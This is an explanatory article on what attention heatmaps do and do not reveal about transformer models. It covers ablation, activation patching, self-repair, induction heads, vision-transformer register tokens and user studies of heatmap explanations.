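A heatmap doesn't show what happens after an attention head adds its output to the residual stream. Later layers can strengthen that output, cancel it or leave it unused, and other heads may have already written the same information. To find out whether a head's reading affected the model's output, researchers therefore have to change something inside the model and run it again.

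### How feed-forward networks change the mixture

A feed-forward network can't bring in information from other positions, but the vector it receives already mixes information from several words, and the network can change the proportions. Suppose one of its units passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. If "film" adds 3 to the unit's input and "dragged" adds −4, the sum is −1 and the unit outputs 0. Without "dragged", it would have output 3.

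In *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) added this step to their analysis of vector lengths. They used integrated gradients to divide each unit's output among the words, so that the shares add up exactly. This let them map the words' contributions before and after each part of a layer. To measure how much a part changed the map, they subtracted the rank correlation between the two maps from 1, so a score of 0 means the ranking stayed the same.

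The feed-forward networks changed the map by 0.21 on average in BERT and by 0.15 in GPT-2. They often amplified links between fragments of the same word or between words in a fixed phrase. But the residual connection and normalization undid most of this change. In most layers, the vector that the residual connection carries past the network is more than twice as long as the network's output. Normalization then shrinks the few components in which that output is largest. When the researchers ignored the 1% of components that normalization shrinks most, the network's effect on the map fell to 0.09 in BERT and 0.02 in GPT-2.

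A map of the attention part alone is therefore a better guide to the whole layer than one might expect, given that feed-forward networks hold about two thirds of a layer's parameters. But it shows only how much each word contributes. If a head brings an athlete's name to the last position and a feed-forward network there turns it into the name of a sport, the map shows how much came from the athlete's name but not that it was turned into a sport.

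### Three ways to intervene

Researchers use three main tests to find out whether a model depends on what a head reads.

| Test | What the researcher changes | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a head (ablation) | Replaces the head's output with zeros, an average or its output on unrelated text | Whether the model needs what the head adds |
| Blocking an edge (attention knockout) | Sets the score between two positions to minus infinity, so the weight becomes zero | Whether information has to pass directly between those positions |
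| Activation patching | Replaces an internal value with its value from another run | Whether the difference between the two inputs passes through that value |

All three can disturb the model in unintended ways. Zeros may be unlike the values the later layers normally receive, and blocking an edge also raises the other weights in the row. Patching is more precise if the two inputs differ in only one respect, such as a single name, because most other values then stay the same.

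Removing a head changes the input to later layers, so the effect on the model's output includes any changes in what those layers compute. Researchers call this whole effect the head's total effect. They distinguish it from the direct effect, which is what the head's output adds to the next token's score without passing through any later layer.

### Why removing a head may change little

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that removing a layer from a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model usually did less damage than the loss of that layer's direct effect, even though later layers may also have relied on it. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and replaced one layer's output at a time with its output on other prompts. In one example, after they disabled attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more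 to the answer than before. Late feed-forward networks, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two reactions restored about 70% of the lost score.

This is self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for single heads as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE} ,$$

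where the logit is the correct token's score before the final softmax and DE is the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the score directly but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

On ordinary text, they found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several models. The amount varied widely from token to token, and sometimes removing a head even improved the prediction. Heads in the last layer also showed self-repair, although no later head could replace them. One reason is the final normalization, which divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that grows with its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the factor falls to $S'$ and everything that remains counts for more:

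$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE} .$$

Suppose the score is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in normalization offsets more than half of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization may account for about 30% of self-repair.

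A large effect from removing a head is therefore good evidence that the model uses the head, but a small effect is weak evidence that it doesn't.

Removing heads in groups gets around part of the problem. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, asked models to name the main object in a photograph. In 80% of cases, no single head of LLaVA-1.5-7B accounted for more than 5% of the answer's score. The researchers then blocked the flow of image information through many different groups of heads and fitted a linear model,

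$$\hat\pi(x) = \sum_h \theta_h x_h + b ,$$

where $x_h$ is 1 if head $h$ is intact and 0 if it is blocked, and $\theta_h$ estimates how much the head contributes. On average, this explained more than 77% of the variance in the score in all ten models they tested. A head's contribution did not necessarily match how much attention it paid to the image, so choosing the heads with the darkest maps was a poor way to find the important ones. There was also clear redundancy. A fairly small set of heads could restore 80% of the score on its own, but the researchers had to block many more to bring the score below 20%.

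### One task, many attention patterns

Later computation can also make very different attention patterns equally good for a task. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, in which "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. A closing bracket has to match the last bracket that is still open, so one would expect the model to attend to that bracket, and earlier researchers had reported such patterns.

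The new models had two layers with one head each and predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly, but most did not show the expected pattern. Wen and colleagues compared the maps of 40 models that differed only in their random starting values. On one 16-bracket string, the average squared difference between two maps was 2.20, compared with 2.85 for purely random maps. Models that always gave every position the same weight were more than 99% accurate.

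Their proof explains how this is possible. A pair of brackets that has already closed doesn't affect what may come next, so the second layer can add up everything as long as each closed pair cancels out. Leaving aside a step that subtracts the mean, the condition is

$$e^{s_{qo}}\, v_o + e^{s_{qc}}\, v_c = 0$$

for an opening bracket $o$, its closing partner $c$ and any later closing bracket $q$ from which the head attends. In "[()", the contributions of the round brackets cancel and the square one remains, which is all the feed-forward network needs to identify "]" as the valid closing bracket. If the two value vectors in each pair are exact opposites, equal weights satisfy the condition and the heatmap is uniform.

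A heatmap can't show whether the pairs cancel, but cancellation matters for performance. When the researchers added a training penalty that encouraged cancellation, the models did better on strings about 16 times as long as those in training.

The patterns are not completely arbitrary, since the condition fixes the ratio between the two weights in each pair. The maps also became much more alike, with an average difference of 0.24, when the first layer could pass on only each bracket's type and depth. Each model may well depend on its own pattern. However, the experiment shows that we can't infer from good performance that a head must attend in the way a person would expect, or infer a model's whole method from one map.

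### Pushing attention towards chosen words

Wen and colleagues compared separately trained models. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, from July 2026, instead changed the attention weights inside trained language models to test whether articles, prepositions and punctuation marks relay context to later words. If they do, giving these function words more attention should help a model use distant context.

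The researchers added a constant of up to 2 to the score of every function word, in every head and layer. Adding 2 multiplies the exponential of a score by about 7.4, but the softmax rescales the row, so the weights change less. The average weight on function words rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B, from 0.0113 to 0.0131, and by 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B, from 0.0112 to 0.0139. These increases are relative, so the share of all attention that moved was far smaller.

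The expected improvement did not appear. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant benefit at any distance, and LLaMA-3.2-3B did up to 5 percentage points worse, though that result comes from only two random seeds. OPT-1.3B improved by an average of 1.6 points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and worsened by 0.3 points at 40 to 90, for a net effect of about zero.

This is good evidence against treating average attention as a measure of what helps a model. It is weaker evidence about individual heads, because the intervention pushed all of them towards every function word, relevant or not. The researchers also confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, so it may have been smaller at the distances where they found no benefit.

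A second experiment in the study is less convincing. At 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the correct name above three distractors 84.0% of the time, and LLaMA-3.2-1B did so 58.5% of the time. The study presents this as evidence that fading attention doesn't limit retrieval. But attention fades faster with distance in LLaMA, so we would expect it to score lower if fading attention did limit retrieval.

### Why did the head attend there?

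Even when the weights in a heatmap affect the output, the heatmap doesn't show why a head attended where it did. A dark cell means a query and a key matched well, but both vectors contain many kinds of information, any of which could have caused the match.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, divide the score into parts that people can interpret. They start with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to write each residual-stream vector as a sum of a few features. A feature is a direction that tends to have a recognisable meaning, such as "this is a first name". Because the score is a product of the vectors at two positions, it splits into one term for each pair of features:

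$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_a \sum_b c_a\, c'_b \; u_a^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, u_b \; + \; \text{remainder} ,$$

where $u_a$ and $u_b$ are feature directions, and $c_a$ and $c'_b$ are their strengths at the query and key positions. The remainder contains bias terms and whatever the features fail to capture.

They applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, which answered "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In some heads, the features for "yellow" and "banana" together raised the attention score, while those for "red" and "banana" lowered it. In other heads the effects were reversed, so those heads attend more when the colour doesn't fit. Both kinds of head can produce a dark cell between a colour and "banana", so a heatmap alone would not distinguish a head that detects agreement from one that detects a contradiction.

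An intervention supported this account. In the yellow prompt, the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one only in these heads' queries. The first group attended less to "banana", the second group attended more to it, and the answer changed to "No".

The method explains each score separately. A head might attend to a word mainly because nothing else in the text matched better, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find such cases. In some of their examples, the part the features did not capture also hid the earlier steps.

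Other researchers divide the score differently. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) looks for small sets of directions in which queries and keys align. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the model's weight matrices into components and shows how much each pair of components adds to the score. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains a model further to make its attention sparse, which leaves fewer links to explain, and then identifies the features behind a link.

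### Induction heads: a pattern that held up

Induction heads are probably the best example of an attention pattern that led researchers to a real mechanism. They continue repeated text. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", an induction head attends from the second "Aunt" to "Sally", the word that followed the first "Aunt". It then makes "Sally" more likely to come next.

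The pattern is easy to search for. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) give each head an induction score, the average attention weight it puts on the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. The score shows only where a head attends, so they also test whether the head copies what it reads. In one head of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the feature for "this token is a line break" at the attended position led the head to write a feature that makes the model produce a line break.

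Kamath and colleagues tested whether the model needed the pattern to complete the sentence about Aunt Sally. In the 3–10% of heads that carried most of the information from "Sally" to the second "Aunt", they removed the features that mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt or uncle. They removed these features only from the computation of the attention scores, so the heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts instead. This test is stronger than removing whole heads because it changes the reason for attending without changing the content to be copied.

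Self-repair probably occurred here too. When the researchers froze the attention weights of all the other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect.

A heatmap of the induction head shows only the second half of the mechanism. Earlier heads attend from "Sally" to the "Aunt" just before it and write at "Sally" that the previous token was "Aunt". Without that information, an induction head could not identify which word came after "Aunt".

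Some induction heads also match words that aren't identical. *HeadVis* shows a head that, in a poem, attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The query contained a feature for the vowel sound, and the key contained a feature for a line break after that sound. The head then copied the line break, as an ordinary induction head would. The induction score misses such cases because it counts only exact repetitions.

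### A pattern that misled

The same viewer showed another head attending from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd, but not from "Nets" to Kidd, although he is best known for playing for the Nets. This doesn't fit the obvious interpretation that the head links teams to their players.

Luger and colleagues suspected that the head detects things that don't belong together. They wrote 185 sentences, each listing five cities as belonging to one country when one of them was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other city. So, at least for places, the head did nearly the opposite of what the first heatmap suggested.

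One dark cell was still unexplained. From "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", the head put a weight of 0.87 on the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written features for Zambia at the position of "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. With the other African countries, the median weight was 0.27. The head was responding to information that the earlier head had stored at "a". A reader who saw only the word itself might well have dismissed the weight as noise or an attention sink.

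The researchers don't claim to understand this head fully, since many of its other examples don't fit the rule. A head can also do several unrelated things. One that helps track line length also links the fragments of long words and the two tokens of a year such as 1776. It attends strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. The researchers found this limit by trying one year after another, since neither the heatmaps nor the feature analysis had revealed it.

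### Which part of the prompt did the answer come from?

People often use attention to find out which passage of a document a language model relied on. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) proposes a score that also includes what the head writes:

$$\phi_j = \alpha_j \; u^\top w_j ,$$

where $w_j$ is the transformed value vector at position $j$ and $u$ is the direction that raises the answer's score. Ranking by attention alone is the special case in which every position would have the same effect per unit of attention. A passage with little attention can therefore contribute the most to the answer. The score covers only the direct effect, so it misses information that reaches the answer through later layers.

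Information can also reach an answer through text the model has already written. If a model writes an intermediate result and then uses it, a heatmap for the last word may highlight that result rather than the passage it came from. Walker and Ewetz (2025) trace these indirect routes in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*. They take the scores from any method that rates how much earlier tokens influenced a new one, set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest to sum to 1. They then multiply the shares along each route back to the prompt and add up the results for all routes, much as attention rollout does across layers.

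Suppose the last sentence of an answer draws 0.1 of its content from passage A, 0.3 from passage B and 0.6 from the model's first sentence, which drew 0.9 from A and 0.1 from B. B's direct influence is three times A's, but with the indirect route included, A's share is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64 and B's is 0.36. Tracing the routes improved several scoring methods by up to 40% on average, but it can't correct a method that scores the individual steps badly. Like Chefer and colleagues' method, tracing discards evidence against the answer.

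## What do attention maps show in vision transformers?

A photograph has no words to label the rows and columns of a heatmap, so software usually overlays the attention weights on the photograph itself. Most of these overlays come from vision transformers, which process square patches of an image as BERT processes words. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard design. It cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 16-by-16-pixel patches, which form a 14-by-14 grid of 196 patches. The model turns each patch's pixels into a vector, adds a vector for the patch's position and places before the patches a [CLS] token that has the same role as in a BERT classifier.

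### From a row of weights to an overlay

To make an overlay, the software takes the [CLS] row from one head or an average of heads, usually in the last layer. It drops [CLS]'s weight on itself, arranges the other 196 weights in the 14 by 14 grid, and enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph. Chefer and colleagues enlarge it by bilinear interpolation, which fills the pixels between the centres of neighbouring patches with intermediate values.

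The enlargement turns 196 numbers into 50,176 coloured pixels. If two neighbouring patches have weights of 0.02 and 0.10, a pixel halfway between their centres gets 0.06, although the model never computed that weight. The colour fades smoothly and can seem to follow the edge of an ear or a wing, but the model had only one weight for each square of 256 pixels. Plain squares would look cruder but show the weights more accurately. Smaller patches add real detail. Some of the best-known overlays come from images of 480 by 480 pixels cut into patches of 8 by 8, which gives 3,600 weights per row.

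An early-layer overlay that leaves out the weight on [CLS] may also show only a small part of the row's total weight. Fesser and colleagues found that in several DINOv2 and OpenCLIP models, [CLS] is the main attention sink in the early layers and patches are in the deeper ones.

Some vision transformers have no classification token, so they have no row of attention weights from that token to the image patches. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) left the Swin model out of its tests of attention rollout because Swin's classifier uses an average of all the patches and its attention layers work within small windows.

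Dosovitskiy and colleagues used rollout to combine attention across layers and concluded that their model "attends to image regions that are semantically relevant for classification". They supported this with example images rather than a measurement. They also measured how far across the image each head attends. Some heads in the lowest layers already covered most of the image while others stayed local, and the distance grew with depth. This second result is sound because it concerns only where the heads attend.

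### Maps that outline objects

The most persuasive overlays come from models trained with DINO, a method that uses no labels. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) trained a "student" network to match the output of a "teacher" network that received a different crop of the same photograph. The teacher's parameters were a running average of the student's. In the trained model's last layer, the [CLS] maps highlighted the objects in a scene, and different heads highlighted different objects or parts.

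To measure this, they kept the patches that held 60% of a head's attention weight and compared that area $A$ with the true outline of the objects $B$, using the Jaccard similarity

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} .$$

This is the area the two share, divided by the area they cover together. The table gives the average in percent for a small vision transformer.

| Patch size | Random baseline | Trained with labels | DINO |
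|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 22.0 | 27.3 | 45.9 |
| 8 pixels | 21.8 | 23.7 | 44.7 |

If the two areas are the same size, a score of 45.9% means they overlap by about 63%, and 27.3% means about 43%. DINO's maps therefore match objects much better than the supervised model's do, but the match is far from exact. The published pictures also show each model's best head.

*Teaching Matters* (2022) repeated the measurement at every layer and found that supervised models and CLIP did much worse than DINO in late layers, but that the gap was smaller in early and middle ones. Three other methods that train without labels matched DINO, so the outlines aren't unique to it.

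A map that outlines a dog doesn't show that the model recognised the dog from those patches. DINO's training involved no categories, so there was no decision about dogs for the map to explain. The supervised model, whose outlines were worse, put 79.8% of ImageNet photographs in the right category, compared with 77.0% for DINO's small model after Caron and colleagues added a simple classifier.

The outlines also depend little on which position the model is updating. *Efficient Self-supervised Vision Transformers for Representation Learning* (2021) found that DINO's heads highlight the foreground even when updating a background patch. This looks more like a general separation of foreground from background than a search for evidence.

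Even in a classifier, an attention map could outline the object when the answer depended on something else. Suppose a model recognises boats by the water around them. Its early layers could copy information about the water to the patches on the hull, and [CLS] could then attend to the hull in the last layer. The overlay would outline the boat and reassure most people, even though the model had relied on the water.

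### Bright spots in the background

DINOv2, the successor to DINO, produced better features but worse-looking attention maps, with isolated bright spots on empty sky or plain walls. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) traced these spots to patches whose final vectors are roughly ten times as long as the others. In the largest DINOv2 model, 2.37% of patches, or about six in a 16-by-16 grid, had vectors longer than 150, while most of the rest were below 100. OpenCLIP, which learns from captions, and DeiT-III, which learns from labels, had similar spots, but the original DINO did not.

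The cutoff of 150 separates two distinct groups in DINOv2, but other models need other cutoffs. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) instead counts the longest 2% of vectors in each model as outliers, so every model has outliers by this rule, whether or not they form a separate group.

In DINOv2, the long vectors appeared around layer 15 of 40, only after a third of the training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. They occurred on patches that closely resembled their neighbours. To find out what these vectors contain, Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on a single vector from each image. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in percent.

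| What the classifier had to identify | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | [CLS] |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch's own position | 41.7 | 22.8 | – |
| ImageNet category | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Type of car | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |
| Breed of pet | 47.8 | 94.1 | 96.9 |

A vector from a patch of blank sky could thus identify an aircraft far better than an ordinary patch's vector could, but it contained less information about the patch's position and was worse for reconstructing the patch's pixels. Darcet and colleagues conclude that large models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their positions to store information about the whole image.

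High-norm patches had an advantage of only 3 points on ImageNet, but Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found a larger one in a smaller DINOv2 model. Accuracy there was 84.5% for a high-norm patch and 73.3% for a patch in the centre. These classifiers show that the information is present at those positions, but not that the model uses it.

A bright spot on the sky is therefore poor evidence that the sky mattered. But it is also wrong to dismiss the spot as noise, because [CLS] may be collecting information about the aircraft from that part of the image.

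### Register tokens

Darcet and colleagues reasoned that the model needs somewhere to store global information, so they gave it extra tokens called "registers". These start with learned values that are the same for every image, pass through every layer and are discarded at the end. In models trained with registers, the long vectors disappeared from the patches and the attention maps became smooth. One register was enough to remove the visible spots, but they used four, which added less than 2% to the computation.

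They also ran LOST, an algorithm that finds objects without labels by comparing the patches' vectors. The table shows the percentage of correct localizations on two collections of photographs.

| Model | VOC 2007 | With registers | COCO | With registers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 11.7 | 27.1 | 10.7 | 25.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 38.8 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 27.9 |
| DINOv2 | 35.3 | 55.4 | 26.9 | 42.0 |

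Registers helped two of the models a lot, although DINOv2 still fell short of the original DINO's 61.9% on VOC 2007. OpenCLIP got slightly worse. LOST used OpenCLIP's value vectors, and Darcet and colleagues noticed that these had no visible artifacts even without registers, unlike the queries and keys. The value matrix seems to filter out the outliers. Attention weights are computed from queries and keys, so an overlay of them would show bright spots that are largely absent from the heads' output.

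A smooth map is easier to read, but it may leave out part of the process. Fesser and colleagues found that registers absorb most of the weight that had gone to sinks on [CLS] and the patches, and that they act as both no-op and broadcast sinks. The overlay shows only patches, so it omits this weight. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) warns that [CLS] may then take its global information from the registers instead of the patches. If so, a clean outline around an object could show the source of only a minor share of the content. Printing the registers' share of the weight beside the overlay would at least make the omission visible.

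Registers may serve a partly different function from high-norm patches. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) found that features from registers correspond more to high-level visual concepts, while features from high-norm patches correspond more to structure and texture.

### Moving the spots without retraining

Retraining a large model to add registers takes a lot of compute. Jiang and colleagues found a way to avoid retraining by looking for the source of the long vectors. In one OpenCLIP model, these vectors appeared right after the feed-forward network in layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active at the outlier positions.

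Jiang and colleagues could move the outliers by editing these neurons. They copied each neuron's highest activation to a patch of their choice and set its activations elsewhere to zero. The long vector and the strongest attention from [CLS] then appeared at that patch. They could also arrange the spots in the shape of a heart. When they moved the outliers to an extra token outside the image, the maps became clean and OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet stayed the same, at 71.3% for the smaller model and 76.4% for the larger one. When they instead removed the activations altogether, the smaller model's accuracy fell by about 20%. The model depends on these vectors, but their location hardly matters, so readers can learn very little about the image from where the brightest spots appear in such an overlay.

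Another of their experiments shows that a bright patch can be misleading. CLIP often misclassifies an object that has the name of a different object written on it. The written word caused errors on 50.5% of about 1,000 such photographs. Moving the outliers onto the patches containing the word reduced this to 7.5%, about as low as painting over the word did. Since outliers attract attention from [CLS], an overlay made after this move would probably be brightest on the word, even though the word had lost most of its influence.

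For DINOv2, the extra token raised LOST's score on VOC 2007 from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% of the model trained with registers. For OpenCLIP, it again made almost no difference. Jiang and colleagues also turned the [CLS] maps into outlines and compared them with human annotations:

| Model | Overlap with the object | Pixels classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 38.3 | 87.6 |
| DINOv2, trained with registers | 33.9 | 91.4 |
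| DINOv2, register added afterwards | 38.9 | 87.6 |
| OpenCLIP | 34.7 | 76.0 |
| OpenCLIP, register added afterwards | 40.0 | 74.2 |

The DINOv2 model with trained registers had worse overlap with the object than the one without, even though its maps look cleaner. The two models come from separate training runs, so registers may not be the cause, but the result shows that a map without spots doesn't necessarily fit the object better.

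Released models differ in whether they have registers. DINOv2 is available with four registers or with none. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues found no public OpenCLIP model trained with registers. *VGGT-Ω* (2026), a model that processes several images of a scene together, adds registers to each image, uses them to exchange information between images and keeps them for later tasks. The same photograph can give a spotted map in one version of a model and a smooth map in another, so it is worth checking which version is in use before drawing an overlay.

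### Deletion and segmentation tests

Researchers usually judge image maps in two ways. In a deletion test, they mask pixels in order of score, as Achtibat and colleagues did with tokens, and measure how the model's accuracy changes. In a segmentation test, they compare the highlighted area with a human-drawn outline of the object.

Chefer and colleagues ran both tests on a base-sized vision transformer. They masked 10% to 90% of the pixels, and the deletion columns give the area under the resulting accuracy curve. The raw attention comes from the last layer, and "last-layer LRP" applies relevance propagation to that layer only.

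| Method | Highest first (lower is better) | Lowest first (higher is better) | Overlap with the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 24.0 | 45.6 | 46.4 |
| Rollout | 20.1 | 53.1 | 55.4 |
| Last-layer LRP | 19.6 | 50.5 | 57.9 |
| Gradient-weighted relevance | 17.0 | 54.2 | 62.0 |

The paper's own method, gradient-weighted relevance, was the best on every measure. A version restricted to the last layer still reached an overlap of 59.9, so most of the method's advantage came from the gradients and relevance rather than from combining layers. Rollout clearly beat raw attention here, although it did worse than random scores on Llama 2. Every patch in a vision transformer can attend to every other, so rollout has no bias towards early positions.

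The tests sometimes rank methods differently. Rollout beat last-layer LRP when the lowest-scored pixels were removed first, but LRP's maps fitted the objects better. One reason is that different maps score well on each test. Suppose an elephant covers 100 patches and the model recognises it by the five patches of its trunk. A map that marks only the trunk is an excellent explanation and does well in the deletion test, but it overlaps with only 5% of the elephant. A map that marks all 100 patches equally has a perfect overlap, but its scores don't rank the patches. If a researcher deletes them in random order, removing the whole trunk takes about 84 deletions on average.

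Chefer and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear whether an explanation should cover the whole object or only the places that decide the label. The deletion test is more relevant to why the model gave its answer. A segmentation test would penalise a faithful map of a model that recognises boats by the water.

Deleting parts of an image produces unfamiliar inputs, as deletion does with text. It also removes pixels rather than the vectors inside the model. If someone masks a patch of sky whose vector holds global information, the model can probably use another uniform patch instead, so accuracy barely changes. The test would then count the position as unimportant even though the model was using the vector there.

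### From words to image patches

Vision-language models answer questions about images. A vision transformer encodes the image, and a language model receives the patch vectors as extra tokens before the question. A heatmap over the image can then show the attention weight from a word in the text to each patch. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviews research from 2020 to early 2024 on explaining models that combine several kinds of input. Attention was the most common basis for explanations in that research, and the evaluations were largely unsystematic.

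The bright spots also appear in these models. In LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, Jiang and colleagues found that outliers from the image encoder also attracted attention from the language model. Adding a register to the encoder removed the spots and left the average score on eight benchmarks unchanged at 46.2. In one example, the cleaned map showed that the model had picked out the wrong person as the "man closest to us". Such a map can help diagnose errors, but this one averaged all the heads and layers of the language model, many of which may have had no part in the answer.

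Kim and colleagues used their linear model to estimate how much each head in LLaVA-1.5-7B contributed, and found that these contributions did not correlate significantly with the heads' total weight on the image. Heads in the early layers of the LLaVA models put a lot of weight on the image but contributed little, while the important heads were mostly in the middle and later layers. The same heads tended to matter for similar objects, even when the objects differed in size and position. Rewording the question hardly changed which heads mattered.

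The choice of which token's row to overlay also matters. For the question "What is the main object in the image?", Kim and colleagues found that image information flowed to the marker that opens the assistant's turn and to the colon just before the answer, with no significant flow to the question's words, such as "object". Keeping only the flow to the marker and the colon preserved 97.7% of the score that the important heads had produced.

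Attention was a better guide to individual patches than to heads. When Kim and colleagues applied the same method to image tokens, the estimated contributions correlated at 0.70 with a weighted attention map. This probably explains why software can speed up such models by discarding image tokens that receive little attention. However, many tokens with large weights contributed nothing important, some because they were attention sinks.

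Only some of the patches on the object helped the model name it, and a few in the background did too. Kim and colleagues suggest that the encoder may have stored global information in those background patches, as Darcet and colleagues found in vision transformers. Ignoring every bright patch outside the object would avoid some sinks, but could also miss patches that the answer depended on.

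## Do attention heatmaps help people understand or predict a model?

Even a faithful heatmap may not help its readers, and only experiments with people can show whether it does. Researchers have run quite a few, but they have measured four different outcomes, sometimes under the same name.

| Outcome | What researchers measure |
|---|---|
| Liking the display | Ratings of how helpful or convincing people find it |
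| Trusting the model | How often people go along with its predictions |
| Doing the task better | How often people reach the right answer themselves |
| Predicting the model | How often people foresee its answer, or whether it will be right |

A heatmap that does well on one measure may not do well on another. If a model is usually right, people who follow it more often will do the task better without understanding the model any better. Students in Pruthi and colleagues' experiment gave good ratings to highlights that hid the words the model relied on. Of these measures, how well people can predict the model's output is the closest to a test of understanding.

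Many of these experiments used heatmaps of gradients or other importance measures rather than attention weights. They are good evidence about how people read coloured words and pixels, but weaker evidence about whether attention weights are worth showing.

### Do experts find the highlights helpful?

*User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025) tested real attention weights on people who might use them at work. Five medical experts each sorted 200 abstracts by type of study, such as systematic review or randomized trial. XLNet, a transformer, suggested a type and gave its probability. Each word's weight was its attention in the last layer, averaged over heads. Depending on the condition, the experts saw either plain text or text with the weights shown by background shading, by darker lettering for larger weights, or by a bar under each word.

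On a scale from 1 to 5, most mean ratings for the highlighted words were near 2, while mean ratings for the model's probability were always above 4. The experts preferred shading to bars, although a common rule in visualization favours bars because people judge lengths more precisely than shades. For systematic reviews, shading had a mean rating of 2.58 and bars 1.75.

The experts also rated shading the least mentally demanding on a standard workload questionnaire, with a score of 37.2 compared with 46.1 for plain text. But they felt they performed best, and were least frustrated, with plain text. Carvallo and colleagues suggest this was because the experts already knew that interface. The scores typically had a standard deviation of about 25, so with only five people, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

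XLNet's F1 score on this task was 0.97, so the experts rarely had an error to catch, and they could probably identify many of the studies without help. The low ratings may therefore be due as much to the task as to attention. Carvallo and colleagues report ratings and workload, but not whether the highlights made the experts more accurate.

The physician who judged CAML's snippets in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* was more positive. The snippet with the most attention was informative for 46 of the 100 codes and highly informative for 22. However, a text-matching method that used nothing from the model scored 48 and 20 by picking the passage most similar to the code's official description. Text matching had an advantage, because the researchers left out cases in which it found no match (about 12% of all cases).

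Developers of new viewers often collect ratings too. In a pilot for *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026), eight people with technical backgrounds tried a viewer for image generators. Several parts got median ratings of at least 4 out of 5, and most participants correctly counted the phases in one example. Their correct counts show that they could read the display, but not that they could predict what the generator would do.

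### Random highlights also increase trust

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, measured trust and task performance separately. They asked online workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from ones written by people who had only imagined a stay. Each condition had 80 workers, and each worker judged 20 reviews. A linear classifier, which gives every word a fixed coefficient, was right 87% of the time. The heatmap coloured the ten words with the largest coefficients, so it was based on numbers the classifier actually used, though these were not attention weights.

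| What the workers saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The classifier's prediction | 61.9% |
| The prediction and a heatmap | 72.5% |
| The prediction and a statement that the classifier is 87% accurate | 74.6% |

A heatmap shown without the classifier's prediction improved people's accuracy only slightly. Adding a heatmap to the prediction raised accuracy by more than 10 points, but it also made people agree with the classifier more often. They agreed with 78.7% of its predictions when they saw the real heatmap and 73.4% when the highlighted words were random. Random highlights still increased agreement significantly compared with the prediction alone, as did telling people that the classifier was only 50% accurate.

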